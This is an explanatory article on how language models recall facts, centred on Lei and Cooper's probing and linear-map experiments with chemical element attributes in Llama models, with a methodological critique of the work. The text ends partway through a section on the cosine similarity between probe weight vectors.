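# Indirect recall in language models: how related facts about an entity become linearly associated in middle layers and weaken with depth

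## How a language model looks up a fact, and what indirect recall means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", a model such as Meta's Llama 3 continues with "12", the correct number for magnesium. The model learned to do this during training, which adjusted its billions of weights to improve its predictions on a large amount of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those weights compute.

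Magnesium also sits in group 2 of the periodic table (its second column) and in period 3 (its third row). Lei and Cooper (2025), in *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, found that the vectors inside Llama models carry such attributes even when the prompt does not ask for them, and that in the middle layers a linear map can turn the vectors for one attribute into those for another. They call retrieving an attribute that the prompt does not mention "indirect" recall. The term also suggests a stronger claim, that the model reaches one attribute through another, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

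The entity is the thing a fact is about, here magnesium (many papers call it the "subject"). An attribute is a property of the entity that has a value, such as atomic number or group. The relation is the part of the prompt that names the attribute, here "the atomic number of".

### From tokens to an answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number below 1000, so "12" is one token, while Llama 2 splits it into "1" and "2". Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers in these models, and the model's layers update that vector one after another. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. A layer's depth is its position divided by the total number of layers, so layer 40 of 80 has depth 0.5.

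Every layer works by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each token has a running total called its residual stream, and the value of that total at a given layer is an activation. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time.

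Word order matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The relation "atomic number" can influence what the model computes at "Mg" in "The atomic number of Mg is", but not in "Mg's atomic number is", where it comes after "Mg".

The model predicts the answer from the last token, "is". After the final layer, it multiplies that token's activation by a vocabulary matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the vocabulary matrix to an activation from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there, a method called the logit lens. In their preprint *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) used it on this prompt in Llama 3 8B and found that "12" enters the fifty most likely tokens only in late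 layers.

### Reading activations and changing them

The logit lens finds only what an activation expresses in the form of output words. A linear probe is more flexible. It predicts an attribute's value from an activation h by a formula of the form w·h + b, where the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on some entities and tests them on others. For numerical attributes the usual score is R², the share of variance that the prediction explains:

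R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and on new data a bad formula can score below that.

A probe that recovers an element's period from an activation about its atomic number may have found only the atomic number. Across the first 50 elements, the set that Lei and Cooper used, a straight-line fit on atomic number explains about 89% of the variance in period, because the two rise together. It explains less than 1% of the variance in group, because group numbers start again with each row, so recovering the group is better evidence of indirect recall.

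A linear formula fitted to fifty elements whose vectors have thousands of coordinates can also easily overfit, because with that many free weights it can match any fifty values, even random ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this risk by finding the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeping only a few of them, which leaves fewer weights to fit.

Activation patching changes the model's computation, whereas probes and PCA only analyze its activations. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces an activation with a different vector, often one saved from a run on another prompt, and lets the computation continue. For example, the researcher could replace the activation at "Mg" in "The atomic number of Mg is" with the activation at "Al" (aluminium, element 13) from "The atomic number of Al is". If the answer changes from "12" to "13", it depended on what the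 replaced activation held at that layer.

### The three-step account

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of how these parts work together. In the magnesium prompt, early MLP layers add many attributes of magnesium to the token "Mg", including ones the prompt doesn't ask for. The relation, atomic number, reaches the token "is". Attention heads at "is" then read from "Mg" and extract the one attribute that fits the relation. When an entity has several tokens, the MLPs add its attributes at the last one. In the idealized example in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), attention first carries "Michael" over to "Jordan", and the MLPs there add the attribute "basketball".

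Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model completed correctly. In their main experiment, they blocked the last token from attending to the entity's tokens across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the entity.

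These models depend heavily on the first token in the text. When Geva and colleagues left the link to that token intact, the 60% figure fell to 40%, but the order of events stayed the same. That order also held for prompts like the magnesium one, where the entity comes after the relation, although in those prompts the effect of blocking the relation was spread across all the layers.

To measure the loading step, the researchers applied the vocabulary matrix to the activation at the entity's last token, took the top fifty tokens, and calculated the share that appear among the less common words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the entity's input vectors, before any layer had acted, the rate was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's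 list included "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token in GPT-2 cut the rate by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Extraction was the last thing to check. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output to the last token had the model's final answer as its top word. The same was true of MLP outputs in only 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's own activation, so attention was not just passing on whatever already stood out there.

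The blocking result is the firmest of these because blocking changes what the model does. The word count is a looser measure, since a word that appears near an entity on Wikipedia may not be an attribute of it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that using the vocabulary matrix to interpret intermediate activations is only approximate. And both models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), are old. Still, in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) call much the same sequence the "canonical picture", which later work has refined.

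### What later work changed

The three-step account predicts that magnesium's group can be found at the token "Mg", because the early layers load all the element's attributes there. But Lei and Cooper took most of their measurements at the last token, "is", where attention is supposed to deliver only the attribute the prompt asked for. The account doesn't explain why the group would appear there too.

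Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, offer a plausible reason. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023, they found attention heads that copy an attribute from the entity to the last token regardless of which attribute is requested. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still copies "basketball". Other heads operate independently of the entity and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, in this case many countries. The correct answer gets the highest score because the heads' contributions add up, even when no single head's contribution would have been enough to select it. Extraction is therefore less selective than the 2023 account implies, and unrequested attributes reach the last token as a by-product.

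The relation also contributes content. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the word count to the last token of the relation and found that words typical of the relation accumulate there, until about layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Some of what a probe reads at "is" may therefore come from the phrase "atomic number" and have little to do with magnesium.

The loading step has also turned out to be messier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B need to retrieve a fact, using 2,000 prompts for each model. They first froze the entity's activation by copying it from one layer into all the later layers, so that those layers couldn't change it. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer was 4.61 on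 average in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen, which has 36.

Next they looked for layers they could skip. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and passed Merkel's activation only through the remaining layers. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Repeating this gives a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed. No single layer held the fact, and the paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the input vector as a step. About a third of the Llama paths (33.1%) and most of the Qwen paths (78.6%) skipped at least one layer.

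When Hochman and colleagues extended their search to deeper layers, they found an alternative path, meaning a different sufficient set of layers, for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and finished later, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. In about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path worked with the end of the other. The search was greedy, taking the longest possible jump each time, so it probably missed other paths. They do not know whether the model uses the alternatives in an undisturbed run or whether these are leftovers of training.

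Another of their tests bears on whether the entity's vector is complete before attention reads it. They gave the later layers the finished activation and every earlier layer the wrong entity. Llama failed to answer correctly in 44.5% of cases, so later tokens evidently take information from the entity while its vector is still being built.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the necessary processing at the entity token is usually complete by a depth of about 0.15, while Lei and Cooper's linear association between attributes peaks in the middle layers. If each result also holds for the models and facts used in the other study, the association at the last token reflects how the model uses attributes after loading them more than how it loads them.

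In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran three tests on 17 models to see whether the account holds across model families. In the first, they disrupted the answer by adding noise to the entity's input vectors, then restored the clean output of one component at a time to see how much each helped recover the answer. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs at the entity's last token helped most, as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the effect of early attention stood out.

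Their second test gave a conflicting result. Holding the most influential attention layer in its noisy state removed only 8% of the restored effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They put more weight on the third test, which silenced five consecutive layers and again showed that early attention is important in Qwen. Their argument is reasonable, but the safer conclusion is that Qwen needs both attention and MLP layers early on. Early attention also mattered in some models outside the Qwen family, including Llama 3.2 3B on the third test and GPT-2 Large on the first, so the difference between families is not consistent, and its cause is unknown.

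The two components may work as a pair. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports a recovery score of 0.24 for restoring the first attention layer at the entity, 0.78 for MLP layers 1 to 8, and 0.94 for both.

### Three claims to keep apart

Statements about indirect recall can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence. The first is that an attribute the prompt didn't ask for can be read from the model's internal states. The second is that two attributes are linearly associated, and the third is that the model uses one attribute to compute the other.

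An attribute is readable from an activation if a probe can recover its value from that activation. For example, magnesium's group is readable if a probe can recover "group 2" from the activation at "is" in "The atomic number of Mg is". For a group probe, this is a non-matching prompt because it asks for a different attribute, while "The group of Mg is" would be a matching prompt. In a no-mention prompt, only the entity has been named so far, and the probe reads the activation at "Mg". To show that an attribute is readable, the probe has to succeed on elements it was not fitted to, and two simpler explanations have to be ruled out. The probe may have memorized which token is which, or it may be detecting a correlated attribute, as with period and atomic number. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control for memorization,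 which is to give words random labels and check that the probe does much worse on those.

Linear association is a claim about two sets of vectors. Write h_number for the activation when the prompt asks for an element's atomic number and h_group for the one when it asks for its group. The attributes are linearly associated if a single matrix W and vector b give

h_group ≈ W·h_number + b

for all the elements, including ones left out of the fit. This claim partly contains the first. If a probe v·h + c reads the group from h_group, then v·(W·h_number + b) + c is a linear formula that reads it from h_number, provided the map is accurate in the direction v uses. The reverse does not follow, because the group could be readable along one direction while the rest of the two vectors had nothing to do with each other.

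Association alone cannot show why the vectors line up. Both prompts mention magnesium and share most of their wording, and on the three-step account both draw on the same loaded entity. This overlap could produce a good fit even if the model never went from number to group. Useful comparisons would shuffle the elements, so that magnesium's number vector is used to predict another element's group vector, or pair unrelated attributes.

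Mediated recall means that the model computes the group from the atomic number, so changing the number inside the model changes the group. This is a causal claim, and reading the model's activations cannot establish it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe how probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

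A probe can read information from a model's activations that has little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness in Google's Gemma 2 9B and split the activations into thousands of component features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false answer. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the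 count from them.

A test of mediated recall therefore has to intervene on the model's activations. Swapping the whole activation at "Mg" for another element's would change every attribute at once, so the experimenter changes only the part that represents the atomic number, from 12 to 11 (sodium, which is in group 1), and lets the model complete "The group of Mg is". The model should now output "1" if it computes the group from the atomic number, and still output "2" if it loads the two attributes separately. The experimenter also needs to confirm that the model now gives 11 as the atomic number, and that attributes unrelated to atomic number stay the same, to rule out that the edit replaced magnesium with sodium entirely.

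Even then, an unchanged "2" would not rule out that the model normally computes the group from the number. If models have backup routes to most facts, as Hochman and colleagues found, the model might fall back on a stored copy of the group when the computed one disagrees with it. A changed answer would be better evidence, but it would only show that the model can compute the group from the number under intervention. Whether it does so in an ordinary run would need a separate test.

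## Chemical elements: reading an attribute the prompt did not ask for

Lei and Cooper's probing experiment tests the weakest of the three claims, that an attribute is readable when the prompt requests a different one. They chose chemical elements because training texts mention them often and their attributes have well-defined values. They wanted to study how a model represents facts it has learned, so they avoided facts it might get wrong. In early trials, Llama 7B sometimes recalled facts about the heavier elements incorrectly, presumably because they appear less often in its training text. Lei and Cooper therefore kept only the first 50 elements, hydrogen to tin, for which they considered all the models confident.

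The experiment covers atomic number, atomic mass, group, period and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts the electrons it shares with other atoms). The three models are Llama 2 7B from 2023 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024.

For each attribute, Lei and Cooper put 50 elements into 11 sentence templates that stop just before the answer, such as "The atomic number of Al is" and "Al's atomic number is", which gave 550 prompts. They ran the prompts through each model and saved the activation at the last token in every layer.

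Their probe is a support vector regression with a linear kernel. It predicts a value with the usual formula w·h + b, and fitting it means choosing w and b to minimize

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, |y − (w·h + b)| − ε)

where y is the true value and the sum runs over the training prompts. The second term ignores errors smaller than ε and penalizes larger ones. The first term penalizes large weights, and the constant C sets the balance between the two. The penalty limits overfitting, since an activation has 4,096 coordinates in the smaller models and 8,192 in the 70B one.

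They fitted a separate probe at every layer and scored it by 5-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, fitted the probe on four and measured R² on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served once as the test set.

### Three conditions for the same target

Suppose the probe has to recover magnesium's group, which is 2. The three conditions differ in the prompt and in the token whose activation the probe reads.

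| Condition | Text up to the token | Token | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The group of Mg is | is | 2 |
| Non-matching | The atomic number of Mg is | is | 2 |
| No-mention | Mg | Mg | 2 |

Reading the activation at an element's name before the prompt mentions any attribute requires a prompt that names the element first, such as "Mg's atomic number is". The activation at "Mg" then cannot depend on the later words "atomic number".

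Lei and Cooper trained a separate probe for each condition, so the scores measure how well a linear formula can recover the group from each set of activations. They don't show whether the group lies along the same direction in all three conditions, and a probe fitted to matching prompts might fail completely on non-matching ones.

With non-matching prompts, a probe might convert the requested attribute into the target, as it could with atomic number and period. Lei and Cooper guarded against this by choosing six pairs of attributes with no direct linear relation.

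That is a sensible precaution, but it works only one pair at a time. Across the first 50 elements, atomic number alone explains almost none of the variance in group, and period alone explains about 6%. A formula that uses both explains 42%:

group ≈ 27.2 + 0.72 · (atomic number) − 9.74 · (period)

A linear function of atomic number and period can partly predict group, because subtracting a suitable amount for each period from the atomic number gives an element's rough position in that period, which is roughly what the group number measures. A linear probe would therefore score an R² of about 0.42 on group even if the activation held only atomic number and period, with no separate record of group. An R² of 0.4 would be weak evidence that the activation holds anything more, while 0.9 would be much harder to explain this way. The scores for individual attributes are therefore more informative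 than the averages Lei and Cooper use for their main argument.

### How the order changes with depth

Probes could recover attribute information in all three conditions. Lei and Cooper expected matching prompts to score best because they name the attribute, and non-matching prompts to score worst because naming a different attribute should mislead the model. They expected no-mention prompts to fall in between. The average scores followed this order only beyond a depth of about 0.6.

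In the early layers, the no-mention condition did best. Lei and Cooper suggest that reading at the element's own token helps, and the architecture almost guarantees this. Before the first layer, the vector for "Mg" is already specific to magnesium, but the vector for "is" is identical for all 50 elements, so no probe could use it to tell magnesium from tin. Information about the element reaches "is" only through attention, and they found that in the middle layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that matter for the fact.

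Near a depth of 0.5, non-matching prompts unexpectedly scored higher than no-mention prompts, so the group was easier to read after a request for another attribute than after no request. The researchers suggest that the model's representations of related attributes are entangled, citing the linear maps between attributes as support. On this view, asking for the atomic number helps the model recall the group.

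Beyond 0.6, the non-matching condition fell to last, and the gap between matching and non-matching prompts widened towards the output. The February 2025 preprint described this as a shift from "superposition", in which related attributes share overlapping directions, to separation. In the journal version, published that October, Lei and Cooper put more emphasis on linear associations that weaken with depth.

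### How firm is the widening gap?

To check that the gap grows steadily between depths 0.6 and 1.0, Lei and Cooper used the Mann–Kendall test, which looks for a consistent trend without assuming a straight line. It compares every pair of layers and counts how often the gap is larger at the deeper layer (a rise) or smaller (a fall). With n layers and no ties, the statistic is

τ = (rises − falls) / (n(n − 1)/2)

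τ is 1 if the gap grows at every step, −1 if it shrinks at every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend. In a 32-layer model, this range contains 13 layers, which form 78 pairs. If the gap grows in 69 of those pairs and shrinks in 9, τ is (69 − 9)/78, or about 0.77.

That is also the median value they found. They ran 15 tests, one for each of the five attributes in each of the three models, and 14 showed a significant widening (p < 0.05, after a correction for multiple testing that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results).

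The significance levels are probably too optimistic. The test treats the layers as independent observations, but each layer's activation is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, and a slow random drift can look like a trend. The 15 tests also overlap, because they use the same 50 elements and because atomic mass and atomic number rise almost together. Still, the trend has the same direction in 14 of the 15 tests, across models of different sizes and two generations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

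The meaning of the trend is less clear. τ measures how consistently the gap grows, not by how much, so a gap that grew from 0.01 to 0.03 could have a τ of 1. The gap can also widen either because the unrequested attribute becomes harder to read or because the requested one becomes easier to read. The requested attribute is expected to become easier to read near the output, whatever happens to the unrequested one. After "The group of Mg is", the last layers have to produce an activation that gives "2" the highest logit, so a probe for the group can read the upcoming answer. After "The atomic number of Mg is", they have to produce "12" instead. The gap can therefore widen even if the unrequested attribute stays about as readable as before.

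The comparison with no-mention prompts helps a little here. Non-matching prompts do better than no-mention prompts at 0.5 but worse beyond 0.6, so the unrequested attribute does weaken relative to a condition in which the model has no answer to prepare. But this comparison also has problems, because it involves two different tokens.

### Could the probes have memorized the elements?

Each element appears in 11 prompts with the same target value. If the folds split those prompts between training and test, the same element appears in both sets, and the probe can score well without learning anything about chemistry.

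A visualization by Lei and Cooper shows how serious this could be. They reduced Llama 3.1 70B's activations on the atomic-number prompts to 50 principal components and plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. In the first layer, the points formed one cluster per template. By layer 50 of 80, they formed one tight cluster per element, each containing all 11 templates. In the last layer, the element clusters remained but had spread out.

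Lei and Cooper also coloured the same maps by group, period and category (the chemical family, such as metals or non-metals). In the middle layers, similar elements tended to sit near each other, although the prompts had asked only for the atomic number. By the last layer, the pattern for group and category was less coherent. They treat these maps as an illustration because t-SNE layouts change with the settings, but the tight clusters still matter for the probes.

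If the software assigned the 550 prompts to folds at random, about eight of the other ten magnesium prompts would be in the training data for any test prompt about magnesium. The activations form fifty tight clusters, one per element, in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe could fit almost any value to each cluster. The probe might score highly on the test prompts even if random numbers replaced the elements' groups. A high score would therefore show only that the activation identifies the element, which the prompt already names.

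Leakage of this kind could produce part of the reported pattern even if the attributes were not linked. Scores for an unrequested attribute would be highest in the middle layers, where the clusters are tightest, and would drop as the clusters loosen towards the output.

The remedy is to keep all prompts for an element in the same fold, so that each probe trains on 40 elements and is tested on 10 new ones. In the main text, Lei and Cooper specify 5-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they grouped the prompts this way. The overview of their code, *LLM knowledge representation*, lists scripts for the ordinary and the non-matching probes but gives no rule for splitting the data. A common software default cuts the data into five consecutive blocks. With that default, each block would contain ten whole elements if the rows were sorted by element, but every element would appear in every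 block if they were sorted by template.

Their plot of scores for matching prompts includes a random baseline, which might show whether the split leaks, depending on what they randomized. If each element keeps one random value across all 11 prompts, the baseline would be high for a leaking split and near or below zero for a clean one. If each element gets a new random value for every prompt, the baseline will be low either way and can't be used to detect a leak.

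There is some indirect evidence against leakage. Lei and Cooper also trained classifiers to pick the correct group or period of an element, again with 5-fold cross-validation. In the middle layers, the classifiers were right only about 60% of the time for group and 70% for period. At layer 40 of the 70B model, most mistakes fell on nearby values. If the classifiers had been trained on examples from each tight cluster, they should have done much better, and there would be little reason to expect their mistakes to fall on nearby values. This looks more like a probe estimating values for unfamiliar elements. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these classifiers used matching prompts, and a classifier with a strong penalty on its weights can do poorly even on familiar data.

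Lei and Cooper left out one whole element at a time in their separate experiment on the spiral arrangement of the elements. Testing the non-matching probes the same way, and comparing them with a baseline that gives each element one random value, would remove most of the doubt.

### What fifty elements allow

Using 11 templates tests whether a result holds when the wording changes, but it doesn't provide 11 times as much evidence, because the 550 activations per attribute come from only 50 elements with a value to predict. If the elements were a random sample, a squared correlation of 0.80 between predicted and true values would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.88. Comparisons between conditions are somewhat more precise because they all use the same elements. Even so, a small difference at a single layer is weak evidence, and consistency across layers and models matters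 more.

Some values also have very few examples. Each of groups 3 to 12 contains only two of the first 50 elements, so when scandium is in the test fold, yttrium is the only other example of group 3. Period 1 contains only hydrogen and helium. A regression probe can partly compensate by interpolating, since it treats group 3 as a value between 2 and 4. But it also places groups 1 and 18 at opposite ends of a linear scale, even though group 1 comes immediately after group 18 in order of atomic number, as with neon (10) and sodium (11).

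Leask and Al Moubayed also caution that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations and respond to more than the property of interest. They rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten model activations without losing performance on the task. In a set of 50 elements, a "group probe" could likewise work by comparing each element with a few reference elements. If sodium's activation resembles those of lithium and potassium, the probe will place sodium in group 1. The model would then have represented a real chemical similarity, but not necessarily group as a separate quantity.

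An R² of 1 would be too strict a standard. In the preprint, Lei and Cooper approximated the final-layer vectors that would produce the number tokens 1 to 50 and fitted a linear formula to them. The formula recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.98, so even a model about to write the right number might not give a perfect score. This ceiling applies near the output and has little bearing on the middle layers, where the non-matching result appears.

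Using familiar elements ensures that a low score does not simply reflect a fact the model never learned, but it also limits the conclusion. Many texts list the group, period and atomic number of magnesium side by side, and few other kinds of entity have attributes that appear together so regularly. Lei and Cooper acknowledge that they tested only chemical elements.

### Reading at the element and reading at the last token

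Matching and non-matching prompts differ only in the attribute they request. Non-matching and no-mention prompts differ both in whether the text has named an attribute and in which token supplies the activation, so either difference could have caused the surprising result near a depth of 0.5.

The curves could cross at that depth because the two tokens play different roles there, even if the request for an atomic number did nothing to make the group easier to read. On the three-step account, the early layers have already loaded magnesium's attributes at "Mg". After that, the activation at "Mg" may increasingly serve to predict the next token, which in "Mg's atomic number is" would be the possessive ending, and this alone could make the attributes harder to read there. Meanwhile, "is" has just received information about magnesium through attention.

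Context may also matter because the prompts use chemical symbols, and several of the first 50 (He, Be, As and In) are also English words. After "The atomic number of", "He" clearly means helium. At the start of "He's atomic number is", the model would probably treat it as a pronoun, unless the template opens with something like "In the periodic table". Mentioning any chemical attribute before the symbol would remove this ambiguity, whether or not the model links that attribute to the group.

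Two further comparisons would separate these explanations. One is to read the activation at "Mg" in "The atomic number of Mg", which names an attribute but keeps the token the same as in the no-mention condition. The other is to read the activation at "is" after a request that has little to do with the periodic table, such as "The price of Mg is". If the group is as easy to recover there as after a request for the atomic number, then the middle-layer advantage arises because the model moves general information about magnesium to the last token, and entanglement between the two attributes is not needed to explain it.

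## Chemical elements: linear maps from one attribute's activations to another's

Linear association is a relation between whole activations, while a probe recovers only a single value, such as magnesium's group. Lei and Cooper tested for linear association separately, by fitting a linear map from the activations for one attribute to those for another. This test is their main evidence that related attributes are strongly associated in the middle layers and less so in later ones.

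### Fitting the map

Lei and Cooper used Llama 3.1 70B and one fixed template, for which their preprint gives the example "In the periodic table, the [attribute] of [element] is". Magnesium gives one activation at "is" when the attribute is atomic number and another when it is group. These two activations form a pair, and each layer has 50 such pairs, one per element.

PCA reduces each activation from 8,192 coordinates to 20. A linear map, with a 20-by-20 matrix and 20 constants, then predicts one member of each pair from the other. 5-fold cross-validation fits each map on 40 elements and tests it on the other 10.

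Without a step like PCA, an exact linear fit to all 50 pairs would not be evidence that the two attributes are related. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a linear map can send every vector in one set exactly to its partner in another if and only if every weighted sum that equals zero in the first set also equals zero, with the same weights, in the second. Fifty vectors with 8,192 coordinates will almost always be linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when all the weights are zero. The condition then holds automatically, even for shuffled pairs. In 20 dimensions, 50 vectors must satisfy at least 30 independent relations in which a weighted sum equals zero, and an exact map requires the same relations to hold for the other attribute.

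Beryllium, magnesium and calcium illustrate such a relation. Their atomic numbers are 4, 12 and 20, their periods are 2, 3 and 4, and all three are in group 2. If the activations vary linearly with these values, magnesium's vector lies halfway between the other two. If this holds for both prompts, a linear map that is correct for beryllium and calcium will also be correct for magnesium, even if it was not trained on magnesium.

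With a single template, each element appears only once per attribute, so the same element cannot end up in both the training and the test data. This avoids the leakage problem that affects the probes, but it also makes the whole curve depend on one sentence.

The score also exaggerates changes in the association. For each output coordinate, the model has to estimate 21 numbers from 40 elements. With ordinary least squares and normally distributed inputs, the resulting errors multiply the unexplained variance on new elements by

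(1 + 1/40) · (40 − 2)/(40 − 20 − 2) ≈ 2.2

If a map fitted on unlimited data would reach an R² of 0.90, this one would score about 0.78. If the unlimited-data R² dropped to 0.70, the measured R² would drop to about 0.35. A steep fall in the curve may therefore come from a fairly mild weakening of the linear association.

### The shape of the curve

R² is high in the early layers, falls, rises to a second peak in the middle layers, and declines again towards the output. Lei and Cooper do not count the high early values as evidence, because the prompts share almost all their wording.

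The token "is" first receives information about the element in the first attention layer, as a fixed transformation of the input vector for "Mg" multiplied by an attention weight. That transformation is the same whether the sentence contains "atomic number" or "group", so at this stage the activations for magnesium and tin differ in nearly the same way in both prompts. A map that does little more than copy its input will therefore score well.

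A copying baseline, which leaves the vector unchanged, would show how much of the middle peak has the same cause. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) used one when fitting linear maps between layers within GPT-2 and BERT, two models from before 2020, and the learned maps were consistently better. If magnesium's unchanged atomic-number activation predicted its group activation as well as the fitted map did, the two activations would be much the same, and there would be no separate attribute representations to relate.

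Lei and Cooper interpret the peak in the middle layers as evidence of a real relationship between attributes, because their probes and t-SNE maps show that these layers organize the elements by chemical similarity. They also use this relationship to explain why non-matching prompts outperform no-mention prompts at a depth of about 0.5. But the general information about magnesium that attention brings to "is" could explain both the peak and the probe result, because it would make the activations for any two requests more similar.

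A peak in the middle layers is also common for properties that have nothing to do with related attributes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probing for sentiment and steering it by changing the model's activations both work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the output. One study in the survey covered truthfulness, refusal and several other behaviours in a 28-layer model, and found that both methods worked best at layer 15. Much of the curve for chemical attributes may reflect this general pattern.

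### A good map without derivation

A high R² on new elements shows that the two sets of activations arrange the elements in similar ways, but both arrangements could come from a common source.

A linear map can relate two sets of vectors even when neither was computed from the other. Gideoni and colleagues recount that, over a decade ago, researchers found similar relationships among corresponding words in word vectors trained separately on two languages, so a linear map can translate between them. The relationships are similar because both languages describe the same world.

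Linear maps can also relate the activations of different language models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted such maps between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. At mid depth, the maps reached an average R² of 0.48 on prompts not used to fit them. They also compared the models with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures how closely the patterns of similarities within two sets of vectors match, on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA was 0.84 for matching prompts and 0.01 when they shuffled the pairing. No model had access to another's activations, so the maps must reflect what the models have in common.

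The common source for the elements could be the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the regular arrangements models form for places, dates and numbers to symmetries in how words occur together. It shows this in word embedding models, which assign one fixed vector to each word and have no later layers that could compute one attribute from another. The study does not cover chemistry, but texts also mention neighbouring and chemically similar elements together, so a similar explanation is plausible.

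The map's score is also limited because it counts all the variance in an activation. If group accounted for 5% of the variance in the group activations and the element's identity for the rest, a map could score 0.95 while getting every group wrong. A more direct test would pass the predicted activation through the group probe, or insert it into the model and check whether magnesium still gets the answer "2".

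### What a falling R² can mean

A toy model helps with interpreting the decline. Let u be an attribute that the prompt did not request, such as group, scaled so that its variance across the elements is 1. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is

x = w·u + noise

where w is the strength of the attribute's signal and the noise has standard deviation σ. The best linear prediction of u from x then has

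R² = w² / (w² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, R² is 0.80 at w = 1 and 0.14 at w = 0.2. The attribute is still present at w = 0.2, but its signal is one fifth as strong.

R² depends only on the ratio of w to σ, so it would also fall from 0.80 to 0.14 if w stayed at 1 while σ rose from 0.5 to 2.5. The noise includes everything else that differs between elements, such as whatever a late layer adds to output "12". We therefore cannot tell from R² alone whether the model removed information about the group or added other information.

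Correlated attributes set a floor. Suppose the activation also contains the requested attribute exactly, and that this attribute correlates with u at ρ. A probe can then predict u from the requested attribute alone, so R² cannot fall below ρ², however weak the signal for u becomes. The full expression is

R² = ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · w²(1 − ρ²) / (w²(1 − ρ²) + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, it gives these values:

| ρ² | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
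|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The last row uses the value for atomic number and period across the first 50 elements. After a request for the atomic number, a period probe's score would barely change even if the separate signal for period nearly vanished. For group, the floor after the same request is close to zero, so a fall in the group probe's score is much more informative.

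### The angle between two probes

The preprint reports a similar curve from a second measurement. Every linear probe has a weight vector, which is the direction in which its predicted value rises fastest. Lei and Cooper took the weight vectors for two attributes at the same layer and calculated their cosine similarity:

cos = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

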